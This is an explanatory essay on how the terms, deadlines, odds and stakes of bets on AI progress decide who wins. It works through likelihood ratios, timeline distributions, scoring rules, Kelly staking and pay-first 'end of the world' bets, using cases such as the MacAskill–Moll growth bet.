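# Bets on AI capability: how their terms and deadlines decide who was right

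## What the terms of a bet fix

A bet on AI capability is an agreement between people who disagree about how fast artificial intelligence will advance. They write down an event and a date, and each side puts up money. Who pays depends on whether the event has happened by that date.

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that US real GDP per capita, or output per person after inflation, would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other bettor put up $240,000 against them. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms.

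That offer contains the parts that a bet on AI needs. The event is the jump in output, the deadline is the last quarter of 2033, the stakes are the two sums, and the odds are the ratio between them, 4:1. The parties settle the bet using a published series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. If they dispute the result, or the Bureau abandons the series, a neutral arbiter decides. A bet's resolution criteria are the written conditions for judging whether the event has happened. The fast side, here MacAskill's, expects the event sooner, and the slow side, here Moll's, expects it later or not at all.

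Any of these parts can decide the winner on its own. If output per person grew at a normal rate until 2034 and then jumped by 16% that year, MacAskill would already have lost his $10,000 to Moll, even though the jump would confirm nearly everything a believer in explosive growth had claimed.

### Why people bet on AI, and the standard doubt

People turn to bets partly because argument has changed so few minds. In Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), a self-described sceptic concedes that neither camp has persuaded the other, despite a great deal of writing on how fast AI will change the world.

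A bet forces both sides to be precise. The economist Bryan Caplan spent about a month working out the wording of an AI bet with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan first describes their disagreement in a few loose sentences, dismisses these as "vague poetry", and then gives the literal terms. The writer Freddie deBoer had a similar motive when he offered a bet on unemployment, wages and GDP. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes deBoer's complaint that terms such as AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people at most mental work) have no scientific definition and so "let people move the goalposts endlessly".

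People can leave the terms of a forecast much looser in conversation than in a bet. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel's written summary puts the probability of an "intelligence explosion" that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20% for Erdil and above 50% for Kokotajlo. In the recording, Erdil gives 10–20% for a narrower event, a feedback loop in which AI systems keep improving AI research with a fixed amount of computing power. His deadline is also later, since he is talking about the next three years, which run from November 2026 to late 2029. To bet, the two men would have had to agree on one event and one deadline.

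The other attraction of a bet is that people lose money when they are wrong. Alex Tabarrok, an economist who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, has an often-repeated line that a bet is a tax on bullshit. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, he explains that bluffers lose money, and that people who know they may have to bet also think more carefully before they speak, so there is less bluffing to begin with. He does not think either side of the growth bet is bluffing, and in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) he says he would side with Moll. Extending a trend line on paper is much easier than turning it into a figure at which its author would lose money. In the forum thread *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research*, a commenter responded to a claim that the effective number of AI researchers might grow 25-fold a year, which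 compounds to about 95 trillion-fold in a decade, by asking for the lowest chance of GDP growth above 10% in 2029 that the claim's author would accept as plausible.

The standard objection to bets is that they are not arguments. Winning a bet gives nobody a reason to accept the winner's theory, and someone with an excellent argument may not want to gamble on it. The economist Tyler Cowen worries that a duty to bet would become "a tax upon ideas". Caplan replies, in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, that the tax falls on thinking out loud only when the thinker then refuses to back down in response to constructive criticism.

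A bet may also fail to show what the bettor believes. The economics blogger Noah Smith points out, in a passage reposted on a forum as *[LINK] Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, that a bet can hedge a risk elsewhere in someone's finances. A translator who fears that AI will take her work might bet on a fast AI boom as insurance, even at odds she considers a little unfair. Tabarrok agrees that this can happen but thinks it is uncommon, because most bets are too peculiar to offset another risk.

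In Econlib's *bets beat the market epistemically* (2021), Caplan argues that a single bet does not "prove" anything but counts in the winner's favour, while a long winning record is strong evidence of good judgment. He expected his own record to reach 22 wins out of 22 within a fortnight. One reader replied that Caplan mostly bets on things staying as they are and finds people who will give him even odds on it. The reader has a point, since someone who bet only on independent propositions that were each 95% likely would win 22 in a row about one time in three. In bets on AI, the side that expects slow progress is often betting that things will stay as they are, so a string of wins for that side means little until one knows the odds.

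### Odds as a probability

The odds carry more information than the stakes do, because they convert directly into a probability. MacAskill's share of the growth bet is $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll. Call MacAskill's probability of the growth jump *p*. His expected gain is then

*p* × $40,000 − (1 − *p*) × $10,000,

which comes to zero when *p* is 20%. That figure is the implied probability of the bet, the one at which neither side expects to gain. In general, odds of *k*:1 against an event imply a probability of 1/(*k* + 1), so even odds imply 50% and 9:1 against implies 10%.

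A person's credence in a claim is the probability they give it. MacAskill would expect to gain $5,000 on average if his credence were 30%, and to lose $5,000 if it were 10%. Moll would expect to gain $5,000 if his own credence were 10%. So if both men care only about the expected money, we can infer from their signatures only that MacAskill's credence is above 20% and Moll's is below it. MacAskill's could be 25% or 90%.

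Someone who thinks an event has a 25% chance of happening by the deadline has good reason to take the fast side of a bet at 4:1, even though they expect to lose three times out of four. A person who takes the fast side at long odds is therefore claiming that other people underestimate the event's chance, not predicting that it will happen.

### Timelines, medians and modes

A forecaster's timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which some AI achievement arrives. A bet usually tests that timeline at only one date. The table gives two invented forecasters' timelines for the same achievement. Each figure is the cumulative probability that the achievement has arrived by the end of that year.

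| By the end of | Fast forecaster | Slow forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 1% |
| 2028 | 22% | 3% |
| 2029 | 35% | 6% |
| 2030 | 45% | 10% |
| 2031 | 52% | 14% |
| 2035 | 68% | 30% |
| 2041 | 79% | 50% |
| 2050 | 87% | 67% |

A forecaster's 10th percentile is the date by which they give a 10% chance of arrival, which for the slow forecaster is the end of 2030. The 50th percentile, or median, is the end of 2041 for the slow forecaster and some point in 2031 for the fast one. Neither column reaches 100%, because each forecaster leaves some probability for arrival after 2050 or never.

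The mode is the single most likely date, which here is the year when the forecaster's cumulative probability rises most. For the fast forecaster, that is 2028, with a rise of 14 percentage points. Yet this forecaster gives only a 22% chance that the achievement will have arrived by the end of that year. An achievement can arrive at most a few years early but can be decades late, so the distribution has a long late tail and the mode comes well before the median.

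The gap causes confusion in public argument. If the fast forecaster tells a journalist that 2028 is the most likely year, many readers will take 2028 as a deadline, even though the forecaster sees a 78% chance that it will pass without the achievement. Readers can also misread a median as a forecast that little will happen before that date. Patel reports that Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which means he gives a 50% chance that it will come sooner. Erdil also sees as much as a one in five chance of a runaway software feedback loop within three years.

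### How far an outcome favours one forecaster

When two people have stated their credences, the likelihood ratio measures how much an outcome favours one of them. It is the probability one person gave the outcome divided by the probability the other gave it. In Patel's summary of the dispute, simplified to exact figures, Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance, and Erdil a 20% chance, that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 in the way Patel describes. If it does, the ratio is 2.5 in Kokotajlo's favour. If it does not, Erdil gave that outcome 80% and Kokotajlo gave it 50%, so the ratio is 1.6 in Erdil's favour.

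An onlooker can use these ratios to decide how far to shift her trust from one man to the other. Suppose she starts out thinking that each man is equally likely to have the better probability. If the event happens, the odds are 2.5:1 for Kokotajlo, so she should put about 71% on his probability having been the better one. If it doesn't happen, she should put about 62% on Erdil's. Neither result comes close to settling whose probability was better, and Patel notes that the two men do not see a huge difference between their probabilities.

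The outcome is stronger evidence about who was right when the forecasts are further apart. If Erdil had said 5%, the event would have favoured Kokotajlo by 10 to 1, while its absence would have favoured Erdil by only 1.9 to 1. Someone who calls an event nearly impossible gains a little credit each time it doesn't happen and loses a lot if it happens once.

### Three ways of having been right

When a bet ends, people tend to say that one side was right. They may mean that this side won the money, that it gave the outcome a higher probability than the other side did, or that it better understood how AI develops.

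People with very different views of AI can take the same side of the growth bet. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and think the explosion in capabilities that technologists predicted is already under way. But they doubt that it will soon lead to double-digit growth, which would need several further conditions to hold at once, including rapid automation across the whole economy and enough buyers for what it produces. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype could also take Moll's side of the bet, and would win whenever he did. If growth stays below 15% through 2033, both will have given that outcome a high probability, so the result won't show which of them understood AI. It also won't show that MacAskill was wrong about what AI systems could do by then.

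When two people bet on a yes-or-no question and stake according to their credences, the winner is always the one who gave the result the higher probability, because the probability implied by the odds lies between their credences. But if the outcome includes the date on which the achievement arrived, the winner may have given that outcome a lower probability than the loser did. This is the central difficulty with bets on the speed of AI.

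Suppose the two forecasters in the table bet at 4:1 on whether the achievement arrives by the end of 2029. Those odds imply a 20% chance, which lies between the fast forecaster's 35% and the slow forecaster's 6%, so both are glad to accept. The achievement arrived in March 2030, so the slow forecaster won, even though it came much earlier than they expected. They had given it only a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 50% chance by 2041. The fast forecaster had thought arrival during 2030 more than twice as likely as the slow forecaster did, at 10% against 4%. If the deadline had been six months later, at odds both would still have accepted, the fast forecaster would have won.

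## What a timeline implies about an event and its date

A deadline bet can pay the wrong side, as the one on the end of 2029 did. Two smooth curves show how often this happens, and how bad the error is, more clearly than a year-by-year table can.

Suppose two people forecast how long some AI achievement will take. The fast side's median wait is 3 years and the slow side's is 15. Both use a lognormal distribution, in which the natural logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. This distribution rules out negative waits and leaves some probability on very long ones. Both also set the spread, which is the standard deviation of that logarithm, to 0.8, so each side puts about two-thirds of its probability within a factor of 2.2 of its median. That range is 16 months to 6.7 years for the fast side and 6.7 to 33 years for the slow side. In this example, "year 6" means exactly six years after the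 forecasts were made.

### Three likelihood ratios

Let *F*(*t*) and *S*(*t*) be the probabilities that the fast and slow sides give to the event happening within *t* years. The two sides bet on whether it will happen by a deadline *T* of 4 years, with *F*(*T*) = 64% and *S*(*T*) = 5%.

If the event happens by the deadline, the likelihood ratio is

*F*(*T*) / *S*(*T*),

which comes to 13 to 1 in favour of the fast side. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is

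(1 − *F*(*T*)) / (1 − *S*(*T*)),

or 36% against 95%, which is 2.6 to 1 in favour of the slow side.

A deadline bet can have only those two results. Anyone who goes on watching will also learn the date *t* on which the event arrives, and for that the ratio is

*f*(*t*) / *s*(*t*),

where *f* and *s* are the two sides' densities. A density is the rate at which a forecaster's cumulative probability is rising at a given moment. We need it because the chance of arrival at any one exact instant is zero on both timelines.

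If the event happens in year 6, the slow side will have won the bet two years earlier. But the fast side's probability density at year 6 is 5.7% a year and the slow side's is 4.3%, so the date as a whole favours the fast side by 1.3 to 1.

Both results can hold because the evidence before the deadline favours the slow side and the evidence after it favours the fast side. Four years without arrival favour the slow side by 2.6 to 1, since the slow side gave that outcome a 95% probability and the fast side gave it 36%. Given no arrival by year 4, the fast side's probability density at year 6 is 16% a year and the slow side's is 4.5% a year, so arrival in year 6 favours the fast side by 3.5 to 1. Dividing 3.5 by 2.6 gives the overall ratio of 1.3 to 1 in favour of the fast side.

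An onlooker who began by trusting both timelines equally would put 27% on the fast one when the bet ended and 57% on it two years later, so by then the two sides were close to a draw. The percentiles also support this, since year 6 is rather late for the fast side (its 81st percentile) and rather early for the slow side (its 13th). Neither side could fairly claim a triumph in year 6, even though the slow side had already won the money.

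### Where to put the deadline

Early dates favour the fast side and late ones the slow side, so at some date the two densities must cross. When both timelines are lognormal with the same spread, they cross at the geometric mean of the medians, here √(3 × 15), or 6.7 years. The ratio for any arrival date *t* is then

*f*(*t*) / *s*(*t*) = (6.7 / *t*)^2.5,

where the exponent is the logarithm of 15/3 divided by the square of the spread. The table applies this to five dates and shows who would win the money under three deadlines.

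| Arrival | The date favours | 4-year deadline | 6.7-year deadline | 10-year deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | Fast side, 21 to 1 | Fast side wins | Fast side wins | Fast side wins |
| Year 5 | Fast side, 2.1 to 1 | Slow side wins | Fast side wins | Fast side wins |
| Year 6 | Fast side, 1.3 to 1 | Slow side wins | Fast side wins | Fast side wins |
| Year 8 | Slow side, 1.6 to 1 | Slow side wins | Slow side wins | Fast side wins |
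| Year 15 | Slow side, 7.6 to 1 | Slow side wins | Slow side wins | Slow side wins |

If the deadline is the crossing date, 6.7 years, the side that the arrival date favours always wins the bet. If the deadline is earlier, the slow side wins wrongly whenever the event arrives between the deadline and the crossing date. For the 4-year bet, the fast side gives this a 20% chance and the slow side gives it 11%. With a 10-year deadline, the fast side wins wrongly if the event arrives between 6.7 and 10 years, which the fast side gives a 9% chance and the slow side 15%. The worst error under the 4-year deadline would come from an arrival just after it, when the slow side would win even though the date favoured the fast side by 3.7 to 1.

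Bettors can find the crossing without working out any densities. The gap between the two sides' cumulative probabilities widens while the fast side gives each month more probability than the slow side does, then narrows. The best deadline is therefore the date when the gap is largest in percentage points. Here the gap is 59 points at year 4 and 69 points at year 6.7. The forecasters who bet on the end of 2029 were 29 points apart at that date. They were 38 points apart at the end of 2031 and again at the end of 2035, so they should have picked a deadline between those two dates.

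The lognormal curves give the event a 100% chance of happening eventually. If the slow side instead gave it a 20% chance of never happening, and kept the same curve for the other 80%, the rule would still work, but the crossing would move from 6.7 years to 7.3.

A single deadline can fail to reward the better forecast when one side is much surer of its date than the other. Suppose the fast side narrows its spread to 0.5 and the slow side widens its own to 1.5, with the medians unchanged. The densities cross twice, at about 11 months and at 6.6 years. An arrival in the first 11 months would favour the slow side, which gives it 3% against the fast side's 1%, because the slow side's wider spread puts more probability on very early dates. No single deadline can pay the side with the higher density for every possible arrival date. The two sides would have to bet on whether the event falls between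 the two crossing points.

A more ordinary obstacle is that bettors rarely state whole distributions. In the forum thread *is this a good way to bet on short timelines*, someone who expected advanced AI soon offered several trades to people who expected it later. A commenter asked what timeline the poster wanted to bet on, and which longer timeline would make someone indifferent to the wager. The poster replied with a graph of two curves, one showing the poster's own view and the other what most people seemed to think. Bettors can use such a graph to find the date at which the curves are furthest apart. Those who don't have one usually choose a round-numbered year and find out only afterwards whether it was early or late.

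### How waiting moves a median

Forecasters who learn that an event hasn't happened yet must drop the probability they gave to dates that have passed and rescale the rest to 100%. This moves their median date later, even if they have learned nothing else. It explains some of the date changes that people often complain about in forecasters who expect AI to advance quickly.

| Years passed without the event | Fast side's median | Median wait still to come |
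|---|---|---|
| 0 | Year 3.0 | 3.0 years |
| 1 | Year 3.3 | 2.3 years |
| 2 | Year 4.1 | 2.1 years |
| 3 | Year 5.1 | 2.1 years |
| 4 | Year 6.2 | 2.2 years |
| 6 | Year 8.5 | 2.5 years |

After four years without the achievement, the fast side's median has moved from year 3 to about year 6.2. The last column shows that from the first year to the sixth, this forecaster will keep saying the achievement is a little over two years away. These statements all follow from the curve the forecaster wrote down at the start, but an audience that heard only the statements would think the forecaster was a crank. The slow side's median also moves, but nobody is likely to notice because it only goes from year 15 to 15.8 after four years.

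The complaint is still fair in several situations, most obviously when a forecaster's median moves further than the original timeline implies. A fast forecaster with the curve above who says "year 10" after four years without the event has changed their mind, and should be able to explain why.

Testing this requires the whole original distribution, because an honest forecaster's median can also shift a lot. Suppose a forecaster initially gives equal weight to the fast and slow timelines, which puts the median at 6.7 years. If four years pass without the event, the median moves to 11.9 years from the start, because the wait rules out the early dates and makes the slow timeline more credible. If the forecaster had published only the first median, critics would see a five-year slip in four years and suspect bad faith.

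Rescaling correctly doesn't restore the credit a forecaster has already lost. The years without the event still favour the slow side by 2.6 to 1, and they would count more heavily against a more confident forecaster. With a spread of 0.3 around the same 3-year median, the fast side would have given an 83% chance of arrival by year 4, and the event's absence would favour the slow side by 5.6 to 1. Someone who named a year but no probability has nothing to rescale, and listeners can reasonably take the year at face value.

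Repeated misses are also harder to excuse. An event with a 64% chance of happening by a deadline has a 36% chance of missing it, so one miss means little. If a forecaster accurately gave 64% to each of five unrelated achievements, the chance of all five missing their deadlines would be about 1 in 170. But AI achievements are seldom unrelated, and a single delay in the underlying technology could hold up all five.

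Asking the forecaster about a fixed date instead of a median is a useful check. At the start, the fast side gives an 84% chance of arrival by year 6.7. After four years without arrival, that figure should have fallen to 56%, unless there has been encouraging news. A forecaster who still says 84% and can't point to any such news hasn't taken the wait into account.

### Choosing a question that separates two forecasters

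A good deadline sends the money to the right side, but the result may still be weak evidence. One measure of a question's worth is its value of information, the amount by which its answer can be expected to reduce someone's uncertainty about a larger question. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no matter with probability *p* is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

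This equals 1 when *p* is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain.

The onlooker who trusts both timelines equally starts with an uncertainty of 1 about which is better. If the event happens by year 4, she will put 93% on the fast timeline and her uncertainty will drop to 0.37. If it doesn't, she will put 27% on the fast timeline and her uncertainty will drop to 0.85. Averaging the two timelines, she gives the first result a 34% chance and the second 66%, so she expects her uncertainty to end up at about 0.68. The 4-year question therefore removes 32% of her uncertainty on average. The same calculation for other questions gives the following values.

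| What the onlooker learns | Expected share of her uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Whether the event arrives by year 1 | 4% |
| Whether it arrives by year 4 | 32% |
| Whether it arrives by year 6.7 | 37% |
| Which of the deadlines at years 3, 6.7 and 15 it meets | 46% |
| The exact date | 49% |

Even if she learned the exact date of arrival, she would still have half of her uncertainty, although the medians differ by a factor of five. No bet on one achievement could settle this dispute, however well the parties designed it.

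The first row shows why a large likelihood ratio isn't enough to make a question good. An arrival within one year would favour the fast side by more than 200 to 1, but even the fast side gives it only an 8% chance. As Dai and colleagues note, measures based on likelihood ratios leave out how likely the event is, and different measures can rank the same questions differently.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find valuable questions systematically. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters, people with very good forecasting records. They asked each one which earlier events would most change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions with exact resolution criteria, adjusting thresholds that made a yes or a no too close to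 certain. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much each answer would change their probability of extinction from AI.

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. This figure is rough because the study was small and the forecasters made some of their estimates in under a minute. One of the popular questions concerned the long-running bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor over whether a computer will pass the Turing test. It removed 0.27% of the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction, compared with 1.68% for a question on revenue from deep learning. The bet could still be a good test of who understands AI progress, because a question can be very informative about timelines even if it is barely informative about extinction.

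A highly uncertain question can still be useless for settling a particular dispute. The instructions for screening questions in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) call for "high entropy", which is sensible for a tournament. But if both sides of a bet give the event a 50% chance, entropy is at its maximum and the result favours neither side. Even though the two sides of a bet on the Mathematical Olympiad gave different chances, 8% and 16%, the event could favour one of them by at most 2 to 1.

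McCaslin and colleagues therefore define a second measure for pairs of people, the value of discrimination. It is the expected fall in their disagreement about the larger question once they learn the answer to the smaller one. Disagreement here means how much each person would gain, in expected score, by adopting the other's probability for the larger question if the other were right. The researchers compare the pair's current disagreement with their disagreement after a yes and after a no, weighting those two outcomes by a compromise between the pair's probabilities for the smaller question. The value is negative when the two people expect to disagree more once they have the answer. It can be close to zero even for a question that both find very informative, if the answer would move them in the same direction by the same amount.

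Choosing informative questions is hard, even for people and systems that know the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together one group that put the risk from AI at 20% and another that put it at 0.12%, and had them search for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. Dai and colleagues asked eight language models to propose informative questions about 293 prediction markets, then measured how far market prices moved around the time each answer became known. The best models did only slightly better than a baseline with random timing.

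For a dispute about speed, the simplest improvement is to use several deadlines. In the example, deadlines at years 3, 6.7 and 15 capture nearly all the information that the exact date would. If the event arrives in year 6, the slow side wins the first bet and the fast side wins the other two, which describes what happened better than a single win for the slow side at year 4. Dai and colleagues found that the prediction market Polymarket already often lists one event at several deadlines.

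Betting on several deadlines requires the bettors to tell them apart. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, said in a talk published by Edge that ordinary forecasters have trouble separating the chance of an event within six months from its chance within twelve. Someone who gives 40% to both is implying, probably without noticing, that the event can't happen in the second half of the year. The extra bets would then add little evidence.

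### Scoring the whole timeline

Forecasters who have written down full distributions don't need deadlines, because they can score the distributions directly. A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting exactly what they believe.

The logarithmic score is −log₂ *f*(*t*), where *f*(*t*) is the density the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) calls it arguably the most popular and important of the proper rules. It is the only differentiable one that depends only on the density at the outcome. Du (2020) points out in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that the difference between two forecasters' scores is therefore the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. A difference of one bit means that one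 forecaster gave the outcome twice the probability density the other did. Arrival in year 6 puts the fast side ahead by 0.4 bits.

According to Mantic, a forecasting company, the baseline score on the forecasting platform Metaculus is 100 times the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the forecaster's probability and the probability from a uniform guess. For a question about a date, Metaculus divides the range into bins and scores the probability the forecaster gave to the bin that contains the answer. If the bins were narrow and the event arrived in year 6, the fast side would score about 40 points more than the slow side.

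The main alternative for scoring dates is the continuous ranked probability score. It compares a forecaster's cumulative probability curve with a step that jumps from 0 to 100% on the arrival date, and adds up the squared gaps. Du objects that this score is best when the outcome falls on the forecast's median, even if the forecaster gave almost no probability to dates near the median. He also shows that expressing the same quantity on another scale can change which of two forecasters scores better.

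Which side of a timeline dispute gets the better ranked score can depend on how one measures the wait. If the event arrives in year 8 and one measures the wait in years, the fast side scores better, because the slow side's long tail puts so many years between its forecast and the outcome. If one measures the wait in logarithms of years, the slow side scores better. Under the logarithmic score, the slow side is ahead by 1.6 to 1 on both scales. This consistency is a strong reason to use the logarithmic score when the dispute is over whether progress is a matter of adding years or multiplying them.

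According to *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022), a major drawback of the logarithmic score is that it works only for forecasts with a density, which the ranked score doesn't need. Two people who have written down probabilities for a few dates can avoid this problem by scoring the intervals between those dates. The logarithmic score also heavily penalizes overconfident forecasters who gave the actual date almost no probability. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that, under certain conditions, it gives the better score to the less informative of two imperfect forecasts. A vague timeline may therefore score better than a sharp one when both are somewhat wrong, and that wouldn't prove its author had insight into AI.

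### Paying according to the date

The same arithmetic can also set the payments in a bet that depends on when the event arrives. The two sides agree on an amount per bit, say $1,000, and whoever gave the actual arrival date the lower probability density pays the other that amount times the difference in their logarithmic scores. If the event arrives in year 6, the slow side has narrowly missed and pays only $405. It would pay $2,920 if the event arrived in year 3 and receive $2,920 if it arrived in year 15.

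The parties can start settling before the event happens. If nothing has happened by year 4, the fast side pays $1,403 for the 2.6 to 1 ratio against it. If the event then happens in year 6, the slow side pays the fast side $1,808 for the 3.5 to 1 ratio in its favor, leaving the fast side with the same $405. In case the event never happens, the parties can also fix a closing date and settle then on the ratio for no event by that date.

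Unlike an ordinary bet, this one has no limit on losses. If the achievement arrived after one month, the slow side would owe nearly $16,000. A safer version uses a link Du describes between the logarithmic score and gambling. If a gambler spreads all their wealth over the possible outcomes in proportion to their forecast, the score determines how fast that wealth grows. Each side could therefore put $1,000 into a pot and divide it over the possible arrival dates in proportion to its own forecast. When the achievement arrived, they would split the $2,000 in proportion to the amount each had placed on that date.

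If the event happened in year 6, the fast side would take 57% of the pot, or $1,139, for a gain of $139. That 57% is also the weight the undecided onlooker would give the fast timeline after seeing the date. Neither side can lose more than $1,000. But when only two people share a pot, each one's money changes the odds for the other, so a bettor can slightly raise their expected winnings by misstating their timeline. The uncapped version removes that incentive, but the slow side then has to be ready to pay $16,000.

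## Odds, stakes and payment

Bettors who don't write down whole timelines usually agree on one deadline and fixed odds that both sides will accept. If those odds imply a probability π, the fast side puts up π of every dollar in the pot and the slow side puts up 1 − π. If the fast side's credence is *F* and the slow side's is *S*, the fast side expects to gain *F* − π per dollar in the pot and the slow side expects to gain π − *S*. Both expect to gain if π is between *S* and *F*, and one side expects to lose if π is outside that range.

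The forecasters who gave 35% and 6% to an arrival by the end of 2029 could have agreed to bet at any odds from 2:1 to 15:1 against. At 2:1, by their own forecasts, the slow side would expect to gain 27 cents on each dollar in the pot and the fast side less than 2 cents. At 15:1, nearly all of the expected gain would go to the fast side. The odds they settle on depend on how they bargain, so agreed odds put only a bound on each side's probability.

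The idea of inferring a belief from a bet comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) explains that he roughly defined a person's degree of belief as the odds at which they would bet. The paper illustrates this with someone who cares only about money and values every dollar equally. Real bettors have other motives. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, the AI safety researcher Nathan Helm-Burger offers $1,000 against $100 that AGI will arrive within five years. If money were his only motive, he would need to be more than 91% confident to make that offer. But he explains that he chose the odds to make a small bet interesting, and that he can't afford a large one because he gave up a well-paid job to work on AI safety.

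### How much to stake

The size of a stake can also carry information about belief. The Kelly criterion is a rule for deciding what share of one's money to bet. For someone with credence *p* who takes the fast side at price π, the share is

(*p* − π) / (1 − π).

According to *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012), this stake maximizes the growth rate of the bettor's wealth, and following the rule is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. If the result is negative, the bettor should either stay out or take the slow side with a stake of (π − *p*) / π.

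Suppose the two forecasters have $10,000 each and bet at 4:1. Under the Kelly rule, the fast forecaster should stake 0.15/0.80 of that, or $1,875. The slow forecaster should stake 0.14/0.20, or $7,000, because they think a loss is unlikely. Matching $1,875 at 4:1 takes $7,500, slightly more than the slow forecaster's stake. The stakes would match exactly at a price of 20.5%, midway between the two credences. *Condorcet Markets* (2023) restates the known general result that when everyone bets by the Kelly rule with the same amount of money, the price that balances the market is the average of their beliefs.

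We could work back from a bettor's stake to their credence if we knew how much money they had and that they followed the rule, but in the growth bet we know neither. MacAskill's $10,000 would be the right stake for someone with $80,000 and a credence of 30%, or for someone with $20,000 and a credence of 60%. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 on the same side at the same odds, but that may be because they have more money than MacAskill rather than a higher credence.

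### When a win devalues the winnings

This report has so far assumed that a dollar won is worth as much as a dollar lost. People who expect AI to transform the world soon have good reason to doubt this. If they bet on human extinction, they can't collect. If they bet on a machine that can do all human work, the payout might come when goods are so plentiful that money hardly matters, or too late to spend on making AI safe. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Barnett and Besiroglu invited people who expected advanced AI soon to bet against them. One commenter asked what there was to win, since neither party would still care about the bet once AGI had arrived.

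Suppose a dollar won is worth *v* times as much to the fast side as a dollar lost. For each dollar in the pot, the fast side then expects *p* × *v* × (1 − π) from winning and a loss of (1 − *p*) × π from losing. The two balance when

*p* = π / (π + *v*(1 − π)).

With a price of 20% and a *v* of one quarter, the break-even probability is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2), or 50%. Someone who gives the event a 45% chance should therefore turn down a bet on it priced at 20%.

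| Value of a dollar won, compared with a dollar lost | Credence the fast side needs at 4:1 |
|---|---|
| The same | 20% |
| One half | 33% |
| One quarter | 50% |
| One tenth | 71% |
| Nothing | No credence is high enough |

So when the fast side refuses a bet, that is weak evidence about what it believes. The slow side doesn't have the same reason to refuse, because if it wins, the world will have carried on much as before.

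Longer odds can make up for the loss if the winnings keep some of their value. Someone with a credence of 20% and a *v* of one quarter will take the bet only if the price is below 5.9%, which means odds longer than 16:1. A sceptic who expects money to keep its value will offer those odds only if their own credence is lower than the price.

The multiplier can also be greater than 1, as it would be for the translator who bets on an AI boom as insurance. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes someone who bets on a crash as a hedge and plans, if it comes, to fund an organizer who will build resistance to the weakened AI companies. A bettor who valued a dollar won at twice a dollar lost would accept 4:1 with a credence of only 11%. Economists call the general problem state-dependent utility, and *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) is part of a long debate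 over whether bets can reveal beliefs despite this problem.

### Paying the fast side first

Caplan's solution is for the sceptic to pay at the start. In 2017 he sent $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who fears that it will soon end the world. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* sets out the terms. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030, and Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth. Paying first gives Yudkowsky money he can use before the world ends, and Caplan is owed money only if the world survives, when he can still collect it.

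Doubling the money looks like even odds, but part of the repayment is interest. A sum that doubles in 13 years grows by 5.5% a year, and Caplan regards the deal as primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below that level. Suppose the sceptic could earn a real return of *r* a year elsewhere, and the fast side promises to repay *R* times the original sum after *T* years. The sceptic breaks even when the chance of not getting the money back is

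1 − (1 + *r*)^*T* / *R*.

With a return of 5% a year, Caplan's break-even chance is 6%, far below the 50% that the doubling suggests.

Vasco Grilo, a donor who puts the yearly risk of human extinction at one in ten million, arranged a larger bet of this kind with Greg Colbourn, who thought AGI was at most five years away and would carry about a 90% chance of doom. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo gave €10,000 in 2024 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028. Grilo calculated that shares growing at 5% a year would have turned his €10,000 into €12,000 by then, which is 60% of the repayment, so he would break even at a 40% chance of doom or default.

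Colbourn has since made similar deals with others. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, by the forum user bruce (2025), describes a $5,000 donation that Colbourn promised to repay in two instalments. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that he paid Colbourn $250 on the terms he had given Yudkowsky. The table compares the four deals, using a 5% real return for the last column and assuming that bruce faces the same risk on both instalments.

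| Bet | Sceptic pays first | Fast side owes later, plus inflation | Sceptic's real return per year | Break-even chance of doom or default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in 2030 | 5.5% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in January 2028 | 21% | 40% |
| bruce and Colbourn, 2025 | $5,000 | $3,125 in July 2026, $4,375 in January 2028 | 21% | 26% |
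| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in 2030 | At least 19% | About 40% |

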